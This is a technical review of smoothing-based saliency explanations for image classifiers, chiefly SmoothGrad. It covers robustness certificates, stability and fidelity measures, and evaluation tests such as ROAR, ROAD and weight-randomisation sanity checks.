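*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) describes earlier work by Ghorbani and colleagues, who found small changes to images that greatly distort the saliency map without changing the predicted class. This is possible because, for a small change to the image, the change in the score depends on the gradient, while the change in the map depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. Dombrowski and colleagues blame high curvature for the vulnerability, so they replaced ReLU with softplus.

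The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixel values, shows how smoothing can stabilize an explanation. Starting from the origin, brightening pixel 1 by 0.063 and darkening pixel 2 by 0.021 leaves the function's output almost unchanged, but pixel 1's derivative goes from 6 to −4. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 assigns about 1 to pixel 1 and 3 to pixel 2 at both points. Both raw gradients are accurate for tiny changes, but anyone who can alter the image slightly can choose which gradient a user sees.

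Making a network's predictions robust to attack doesn't necessarily make its explanation maps robust. Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of two MNIST networks and measured the share of the top quarter of pixels that stayed in the top quarter. It was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 58.5% for one trained to resist attacks on its classifications. Training directly for stable maps raised it above 80%.

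Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, found a much larger benefit on MNIST from ordinary adversarial training, which reduced the largest change in a gradient-based map from 2.32 to 0.21. But they looked for the largest change among 50 random alterations, which are far milder than a deliberate attack. Two maps rescaled to length 1 can differ by at most 2, so these maps were evidently not rescaled, and some of the drop may reflect smaller gradients.

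### Guarantees for the top-ranked pixels

Pixels can swap places in the ranking even when the change in the map is limited. Levine and colleagues therefore developed Sparsified SmoothGrad. For each noisy copy of the image, it gives a score of 1 to the pixels with the largest absolute derivatives, such as the top 10%, and 0 to the rest. A pixel's average score is the share of copies in which it was in the top group. Because the method discards the derivatives' signs and sizes before averaging, the map is no longer the gradient of the blurred model.

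The certificate is a number of top-K pixels that must stay in the top K for every image within a distance ρ. It relies on a rule for pairs of pixels. If their scores are sᵢ and sⱼ, pixel i can't fall below pixel j as long as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(sᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ sⱼ

With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2, for example, a pixel with a score of 0.60 stays ahead of every pixel that scores 0.48 or less.

The scores are estimates, so the certificate has to allow for sampling error in all of them at once. With the usual 50 noisy copies, Levine and colleagues calculate a margin of 0.395 per score at 95% confidence. Two pixels would then need scores at least 0.79 apart, which makes the certificate useless. They used 8,192 copies instead, which reduced the margin to 0.031. According to their theorem, with σ = 0.2, a pixel that ranks in the top 10% for at least half of these copies will stay in the top 31% of the smoothed map.

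They tested the method on 64 ImageNet photographs with ρ = 0.03. That distance equals changing one colour value of one pixel by about eight brightness levels, or every value by a fiftieth of a level. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave useful guarantees, but averaging absolute or squared derivatives, rescaled to between 0 and 1, gave practically none. For squared derivatives, the certificate never covered more than 0.023% of the top pixels. A few very large derivatives seem to cause this by squeezing the other scores together near zero. Capping the largest 1% gave guarantees almost as good as those from full sparsification.

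A certificate is a lower bound on a map's stability. The true stability can be far higher, so a map with a weak certificate may still be hard to change. When Levine and colleagues attacked maps on CIFAR-10, a capped version of their method resisted much better than SmoothGrad, but averaging squared derivatives worked about as well as the capped version.

### Guarantees for single pixels

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify pixels individually, for any explanation method. They add noise to the image 100 times, compute an explanation map each time and label each pixel "important" if it is in the top K% and "unimportant" otherwise. If they can be confident that a pixel gets the same label more than 75% of the time, they certify the label. Otherwise they leave the pixel grey.

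The guarantee covers every image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(0.75), which is 0.10 at the paper's noise scale of σ = 0.15. The theorem states that the output for a certified pixel will be identical throughout this distance, but the argument supports only the slightly weaker claim that the pixel's majority label stays the same. If a pixel is important in 76% of noisy copies of one image, the share can fall to 52% for an image 0.10 away. The majority label is still "important", but the pixel no longer passes the 75% threshold and would turn grey.

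Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 explanation methods, using 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. On ResNet-18, raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation had close to 0% of their pixels certified when computed at the input. RISE did best, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network by fixed rules. Raw gradients nevertheless had the best certified localisation at the input, but this result is based on the very few pixels that remained.

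Stricter certificates need more samples. At a threshold of 95%, every method's certification rate fell to zero, which was unavoidable with 100 copies. A pixel with a 95% chance of getting a label would get it in all 100 copies 0.6% of the time, which is more than the 0.1% error rate Anani and colleagues allowed.

### A guarantee for the prediction

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) uses "stability" in a different sense. An explanation in this paper is a selection of features, such as a quarter of the patches in a photograph. It is stable if a classifier that sees only those patches keeps its prediction when more patches are revealed. The guarantee concerns the prediction and doesn't show whether a slightly different photograph would get the same explanation.

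To obtain it, they smooth the classifier itself. They keep each visible patch with probability λ, black out the rest, and average the class probabilities over many such random masks. Revealing one more patch can change a probability by at most 1, and it matters only in the fraction λ of masks that keep the patch, so the average changes by at most λ. The prediction is therefore safe for up to

(highest class probability − second highest) / 2λ

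added patches. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 1/8, the result is 2.8, so any two patches can be added. A similar formula, using the probabilities for the full image, covers removing patches that are not part of the explanation.

Xue and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into 64 patches. With λ = 1/8, the formula can't guarantee stability for more than four added patches, even with a completely confident classifier, and with λ above 1/2 it can't guarantee it for any. Attacks on 250 photographs suggested that predictions often survived changes to as much as half the image, so the guarantee is very conservative. Unlike the other certificates, it can be computed exactly, because they construct a set of only 64 masks that meets the theorem's conditions.

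They reject Gaussian noise for this purpose because it can reveal features that the explanation is supposed to hide. When smoothing with masks, a smaller λ gives a stronger guarantee but hides more of the image, and accuracy falls, especially for ResNet50. The smoothed classifier makes the actual predictions, so there is no hidden surrogate.

### Stability across training sets

Ye and Farnia ask how much a map depends on the data used to train the network. They prove an upper bound on the effect of replacing one training example, and for SmoothGrad the bound shrinks in proportion to

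σ^(−1/(βc + 1))

Here β measures how quickly the slope of the training loss can change, and c sets the size of the training steps. The paper summarises this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but that is accurate only when βc is close to zero. Doubling σ lowers the bound by 29% if βc = 1, but by only 7% if βc = 9.

SmoothGrad's bound is also not always lower than the raw gradient's. If every layer's weight matrix has norm 1, SmoothGrad's bound is lower only when σ exceeds 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of layers. Even when it is lower, comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that one map is more stable than the other.

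The experiments are therefore better evidence. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps for 512 test images, with and without 15% noise. They also compared networks with different training procedures and architectures, including ConvNeXt-T and the transformer Swin-T. In the table, overlap is the number of pixels in the top 500 of both maps divided by the number in the top 500 of at least one.

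| Networks compared | Map | Structural similarity, before → after smoothing | Overlap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, separate training sets | Raw gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| ResNet50, separate training sets | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| ResNet50, separate training sets | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| ResNet50, different training procedures | Raw gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
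| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Raw gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap between raw gradient maps from networks trained on separate training sets, but only to 0.122, which means that the networks share about 109 of their top 500 pixels. Most of the disagreement remains, much as Woerl and colleagues found for networks with different random initializations.

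Ye and Farnia measure the loss of fidelity as the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. This distance rose consistently with σ on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also prove that for raw gradients the distance is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the weights. For a photograph with σ = 0.15, σ√m is 58. If the network has k layers and each weight matrix has norm 1, Λ is k − 1, so the bound is 58(k − 1). But no two gradients of such a network can differ by more than 2, so at ordinary noise levels the bound doesn't show how much fidelity is lost.

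### Improving both at once

Yeh and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that moderate smoothing can make explanations both more stable and more faithful. They measure instability by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map Φ(x) when the input moves by at most r. They measure unfaithfulness by infidelity, the average squared prediction error mentioned in the first section:

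E[(I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change subtracted from the input.

The evaluation used 50 images from each dataset. In the MNIST results below, the perturbation I replaces the whole digit with a noisy blank image. For the other datasets, it blanks out random squares. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Data | Map | Max-sensitivity, before → after smoothing | Infidelity, before → after |
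|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Guided Backpropagation times input | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

The improvement in infidelity is large on MNIST and negligible on ImageNet. Low infidelity also doesn't guarantee low sensitivity. The ImageNet map that Yeh and colleagues optimised for infidelity reached 0.04, but its sensitivity of 1.33 was worse than that of the unsmoothed gradient.

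The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they measure faithfulness differently. Ye and Farnia measure it against the unsmoothed map, as the explanation gap does, so smoothing can only make their measure worse. Infidelity depends on which changes one wants to predict, so *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the distribution of these changes part of the criterion. Yeh and colleagues prove that the raw gradient has the lowest possible infidelity for extremely small changes to single pixels, so the trade-off holds in that case and smoothing can't lower infidelity.

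Smoothing can lower infidelity for larger input changes. In the worked example, if pixel 1 changes by 0.1 in either direction, the infidelity is 0.36 for the raw gradient and 0.009 for SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1.

Yeh and colleagues also give general conditions under which smoothing helps, by proving that the smoothed map's infidelity is at most C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps around the input. C₁ is small if the model responds similarly to the changes throughout the neighbourhood, even though the maps differ. C₂ is small if some maps overestimate the model's response and others underestimate it, so that their errors cancel. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, cancellation must remove more than 40% of the squared error before the theorem guarantees any improvement.

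The theorem's stated condition, that C₁ is at most 0.71, is too weak. At C₁ = 0.5 the formula gives a negative upper bound on a squared error, which is impossible, so C₁ has to be below 0.25. Both constants are worst cases over all inputs, so they are hard to check for a real network.

More smoothing eventually stops helping. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

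Lower infidelity may not make a map more useful to people. In another experiment, 16 people used maps to judge whether a classifier relied on a picture or on its caption. Smoothing the gradient reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct answers rose only from 47% to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. With maps optimised for low infidelity, 88% of answers were correct.

### The perfectly stable map

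A map that is the same for every image has a max-sensitivity of zero and would pass Anani and colleagues' test at every pixel. In their experiments, raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation came close to this case at the last layer of ResNet-18, where they produced almost constant grid patterns. These maps had the highest certification rates but were no better than chance at locating the right photograph in a grid of four. Xue and colleagues' criterion has a similar loophole. An explanation that selects every feature is always stable because no features are left to add.

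As σ grows, SmoothGrad approaches the same limit. The bound L√(2/π)/σ shrinks towards zero, so the maps of any two images become nearly identical. A constant map is correct for a linear model, because each pixel has the same effect in every image, but it gives no information about why an image classifier labelled two photographs differently.

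## What tests of smoothed explanations have found

A perfectly stable map can be useless, so a smoothing method also needs evidence that the pixels it highlights affect the network's output. Researchers have tested this by removing pixels, randomising the network's weights, shifting its inputs and asking people to use the maps. SmoothGrad does well in some of these tests and badly in others, and a small change to a single test can reverse its rank. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what replaces a removed pixel and whether a strongly negative score counts as important.

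### Removing pixels and retraining

In the deletion test, a network's output may fall simply because the network saw no images with holes during training. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with ResNet-50, which is 76.68% accurate on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with such holes reached 63.53%, so most of the information remained in the images.

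In the ROAR (remove and retrain) test, Hooker and colleagues compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images. If the map is good, accuracy should fall sharply. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101, and trained five networks for each setting. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with a simple edge detector. They also ran the opposite test, which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, so higher accuracy indicates a better map.

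Removing the top 90% of the pixels leaves the lowest-ranked tenth. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, with this tenth and with the highest-ranked tenth. All the smoothed maps are based on raw gradients.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, lowest tenth left | Birdsnap, highest tenth left | Food-101, lowest tenth left | Food-101, highest tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
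| Raw gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

With all pixels present, accuracy was 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, far less than removing pixels at random. The squared and variance forms did far better than random, reducing accuracy on ImageNet to 11.09% and 10.41%, respectively. Hooker and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad takes more computation than a single gradient and ranks pixels less accurately, while the other two forms are a large improvement.

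The other columns make this conclusion doubtful. When only the highest-ranked tenth is kept, SmoothGrad does better than both of its variants. Hooker and colleagues gave this version of the test little weight because most methods scored within a narrow range. But either end of SmoothGrad's ranking alone is enough for almost full accuracy, which would be very unlikely if the ranking were no better than chance.

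### Strongly negative scores

ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes those with large negative scores last. If a map scores one pixel 5, eight pixels near 0 and one pixel −5, removing the top 90% takes out the eight that hardly matter but leaves the one scored −5, even though the network is as sensitive to it as to the one scored 5. The information left in that pixel then worsens the map's result. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this the sign issue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad avoid it because squares and variances are never negative, and Cai and colleagues consider ROAR's comparison between them and signed maps unfair.

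Removal can even make a negatively scored feature more informative. Imagine a dataset in which wheels are visible in all 100 photographs of cars, in 50 of 100 photographs of trucks and in no other images. If a network treats wheels as evidence for "car" and against "truck", removing the highest-scoring pixels deletes the wheels from the cars but leaves them on the trucks. The share of photographs with wheels that show trucks then rises from a third to all of them, and the retrained network can learn to identify trucks by their wheels.

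Cai and colleagues present a theorem that such features always become more informative, but their proof relies on an approximation. The result holds whenever the feature is at least as common in the class as in the rest of the data, as in the truck example, but it can fail if the feature is rarer in the class.

Negative scores can also come from the step that turns class scores into probabilities. If a feature raises the score for "truck" by 1 and every other score by 2, the probability of "truck" falls. A map of the probability then gives the feature a negative score even though it raises the score for "truck".

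Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them. On three small datasets, with 90% of the pixels replaced, this reversed the ranking of SmoothGrad and the raw gradient. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy under ROAR, where lower is better, was 74.05% for the raw gradient and 84.16% for SmoothGrad. When the top tenth of pixels was kept, so that higher is better, accuracy was 72.58% for the raw gradient and 83.45% for SmoothGrad.

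Instead of training a new network, they also retrain only the last layer of the original, briefly and on a tenth of the data. This is about 100 times faster and keeps the tested network closer to the one the map is meant to explain. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy after each test replaced 40% of the pixels. Before replacement, accuracy was 76.13% for ResNet50 and 81.47% for the transformer Swin-T.

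| Map | ResNet50, lowest scores removed (higher is better) | ResNet50, largest scores removed (lower is better) | Swin-T, lowest scores removed (higher is better) | Swin-T, largest scores removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27 | 43.27 | 51.62 | 51.62 |
| Raw gradient | 36.37 | 32.74 | 49.65 | 54.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99 | 22.64 | 43.77 | 29.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.89 | 25.72 | 57.39 | 54.91 |
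| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 57.55 | 22.26 | 69.33 | 38.52 |

SmoothGrad is worse than random in the first test and much better than random in the second, on both networks. The first test depends on the signs of the scores, because it removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, starting with the most strongly negative. Smilkov and colleagues displayed absolute values for photographs, so the second test is closer to how people normally see SmoothGrad maps. SmoothGrad also beats both the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients in the second test. This advantage doesn't extend to the small datasets, where SmoothGrad does slightly worse than the raw gradient with 90% of the pixels removed.

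Cai and colleagues score each method by the area between its two accuracy curves, over removals of 10% to 90%. SmoothGrad scores higher than the raw gradient on all five networks, including 9.58 against 2.84 on ResNet50 and 14.43 against −5.02 on Swin-T. It scores lower than Integrated Gradients on every network except Swin-T, where Integrated Gradients scores 3.31. Combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients gives the best score on both ImageNet networks, at about 30.

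The test may favour Integrated Gradients, because the value that replaces removed pixels is also the baseline from which Integrated Gradients measures each pixel's contribution. Han and colleagues found that a method does well when a test changes the input in the same way the method does. Cai and colleagues also had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to win, and they treat its high rank as a sign that their test works, so the test can't independently confirm that expectation.

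Their explanation of why the combined method works is also incomplete. They give the example f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², for which Integrated Gradients scores both features zero at (1, 1) because the gradient is zero along the whole path from (0, 0). They suggest that adding noise to the path reveals the interaction between the features. But the derivative for x₁ at a noisy point on this path is 2(ε₁ − ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are the noise in the two features. This averages to zero, so the combined method also scores both features zero. The method's real improvement on Swin-T must therefore come from something this example lacks.

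Cai and colleagues didn't retest SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, and the sign issue can't fully explain why those methods did well in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues also tested squared single gradients without averaging. Squaring removes the signs there too, but the results were only slightly better than random, so averaging over noisy copies evidently helped. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* uses the name SmoothGrad-Squared for the square of the finished average. This ranks pixels in the same order as the absolute value of SmoothGrad, so results for it don't apply to the average of squares that Hooker and colleagues tested.

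### The shape of the holes

A retrained network can also learn from where pixels are missing. For instance, if the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, and a map correctly highlights the object, the location of the removed pixels reveals the answer. ROAR would then rate a correct map as worthless. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that missing pixels could serve as cues, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured how much they reveal.

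Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images from only black-and-white masks marking which pixels would be removed based on a map. Masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad gave an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with about 85% for complete images. In ROAR, the network's accuracy on images with holes may therefore reflect the shape of the holes more than the remaining pixels.

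They describe the problem with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling the holes. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the test should measure, the information the image adds once the mask is known. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the part of the mask's information that the filled image doesn't reveal. A constant fill shows exactly where the holes are, so the third term is zero and all the mask's information counts towards the result.

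Rong and colleagues therefore make the removed pixels hard to detect. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and add a little noise. They solve a system of equations to find all the missing values at once when neighbouring pixels have also been removed.

With the constant fill, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad ranked last among four versions of Integrated Gradients when the most important pixels were removed first, but first when the least important were removed first. With the neighbour fill, it ranked first in both orders. The squared and variance forms came third and fourth, almost the reverse of Hooker and colleagues' result. Across all eight maps in the study, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 with the constant fill to 0.61 with the neighbour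 fill.

Retraining also mattered less with the neighbour fill. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rank correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend using the neighbour fill without retraining, a method they call ROAD (remove and debias), which takes about 1% of ROAR's time.

These results are for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, because Rong and colleagues didn't smooth the raw gradient. The squared form of Guided Backpropagation was among the best, so the results don't show that plain averaging always beats averaging squares. On Food-101, the neighbour fill improved agreement between the two removal orders when the model was retrained but slightly reduced it when the model wasn't, which weakens the case for skipping retraining on larger images. Cai and colleagues object that a fill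 unrelated to a method's baseline can introduce its own bias.

### Tests that favour smooth or grainy maps

When the pixels in the top-ranked half for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad were removed without retraining, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 14.7% with the constant fill, 45.6% with the neighbour fill and 66.6% when a generative network filled in the missing pixels. Removing the least important tenth reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 74.3% with the constant fill, but only to 82.2% with the neighbour fill. Much of the drop in accuracy under the constant fill therefore comes from the fill itself.

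The neighbour fill also has a weakness, because it can restore isolated pixels much better than whole patches. Given the correct map of the model that adds up every other pixel in a strip, the test removes exactly the pixels the model uses. If brightness changes steadily along the strip, the fill restores those pixels almost perfectly and the model's score barely moves, so the test would rate the correct map as useless. A smoother map that led the test to remove a solid block of pixels could change the score more, even though half the pixels in the block don't affect it.

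Retraining doesn't remove this preference for compact maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. A network can infer much of what is missing when the removed pixels are scattered, as it did when 90% of the pixels were removed at random. Neither of their controls removed a compact region at a random position, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may owe some of their advantage to the shape of the regions they remove.

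Other tests may favour grainy maps, as Muzellec and colleagues found when they compared scores for uninformative maps made of scattered pixels with scores for ones made of soft spots. The same comparison would be a useful control for any removal test.

The choice of fill doesn't always change the outcome. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten explanation methods using black pixels as the fill, and reports consistent trends with blurring, noise and other fills.

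### Randomising the weights

A much weaker requirement is that a map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input, and comparing the map before and after each step. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

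Raw gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, so they can't explain what the trained network learned. Raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Smoothing can't fix a method that fails the weight-randomisation test, because if randomising the weights leaves the map for every noisy copy of the input unchanged, it also leaves the average of those maps unchanged.

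After only the top layers were randomised, the signed scores from Integrated Gradients had almost no rank correlation with the originals, but their absolute values remained similar and the outline of a bird was still visible. A viewer who sees only absolute values could mistake the map of a largely random network for that of a trained one.

Adebayo and colleagues show how such outlines arise in a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter's weights for the nearby units that are on. In a flat area these units are all on or all off, so the gradient is uniform. At an edge only some are on, so the gradient changes and the edge stands out. SmoothGrad maps of this network also outline the edges. A map can therefore trace an object even if the network has learned nothing about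 it.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports that maps from methods that leave backpropagation unmodified change when the network's weights are randomised. It suggests that randomisation makes the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. Some of the change in a map may therefore be extra noise. Smoothing would reduce that noise, so a smoothed map could appear less sensitive to the weights than it is.

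The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, because they highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, so a meaningless pattern generated from the weights would also pass.

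### Shifting the inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, adjusting the constants in the first layer to keep the outputs the same. If a unit originally computes w·x + b and the shift adds m to the input, the new constant is b − w·m. Both networks have the same weights and gradients, and both are 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the two networks' saliency maps should also be identical.

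SmoothGrad passes or fails the input-shift test along with the method it is applied to. It passes with raw gradients because the noisy copies all shift by the same amount and each keeps the same gradient. It fails with gradient times input. For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.3 and a constant gradient of 2, its smoothed score is 0.6. Shifting the pixel's value to −0.7 changes the score to −1.4, and averaging over more noisy copies does not remove the difference.

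Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad passes with a black baseline but fails with a baseline of zeros. A value of 0 means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the method compares the digit with a different image in each. This failure could be seen as a mistake in choosing the baseline, avoidable by defining the baseline as an image instead of a number.

A black baseline doesn't always keep Integrated Gradients unaffected by shifts in the input. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every input and compensated for it inside the network, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients map with every baseline they tried. Such shifts don't affect the raw gradient or SmoothGrad applied to it, though this doesn't show that either map is faithful.

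### Whether smoother maps help people

In Yeh and colleagues' experiment, smoothing the gradient left people's answers no better than guessing. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from smoothing. But they did well with maps optimised for low infidelity, so a large benefit would probably have been visible.

In a 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 students preferred cleaner explanation maps, but they only rated the maps and didn't use them to predict a network's behavior or correct it. The cleaner maps also came from networks that were trained differently, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of smoothing an explanation after training.

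Whether people like or trust an explanation is a poor measure of how well it helps them perform a task. Galinkin reviews studies in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random, and data scientists relied too heavily on explanation tools. In one experiment, people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients didn't help them, but the weights of a simple linear model trained to imitate the language model did. Galinkin doesn't say that any of these studies compared smoothed maps with unsmoothed ones.

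Elisha and colleagues point out that a user may ask why a network chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", whereas insertion and deletion tests track the probability of one class. They propose measuring how the difference between two classes' probabilities changes as pixels are removed. A map of general dog features might do well on deletion and badly on this measure. Smoothing can't fix that, because averaging maps for "husky" still gives a map for "husky". Elisha and colleagues compute their measures without human participants, and they describe user studies as costly and often specific to one task.

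### Newer methods against SmoothGrad

The retraining and fill-in comparisons by Hooker, Rong, Cai and their colleagues don't include NoiseGrad, FusionGrad, FORGrad, SmoothDiff, AdaptGrad, SpectralLens or WassersteinGrad. The reported gains of these methods over SmoothGrad come from experiments by the researchers who proposed them. Those researchers also chose the networks, the measures and SmoothGrad's settings. Bykov and colleagues' test of NoiseGrad and FusionGrad on pasted digits comes closest to a test with a known answer. FusionGrad and WassersteinGrad both improved stability much more than faithfulness.

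Plain SmoothGrad can be easy to beat. On ResNet50, unfiltered SmoothGrad-Squared scored almost as well as SmoothGrad with FORGrad's filtering and beat SpectralLens on deletion. When a new method is compared only with plain SmoothGrad, its improvement may therefore come from ignoring signs.

Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, an older combination, has more support from tests by groups that did not propose it. It did well in Rong and colleagues' corrected test and in Cai and colleagues' ImageNet tests, although it had done worse than random in ROAR.
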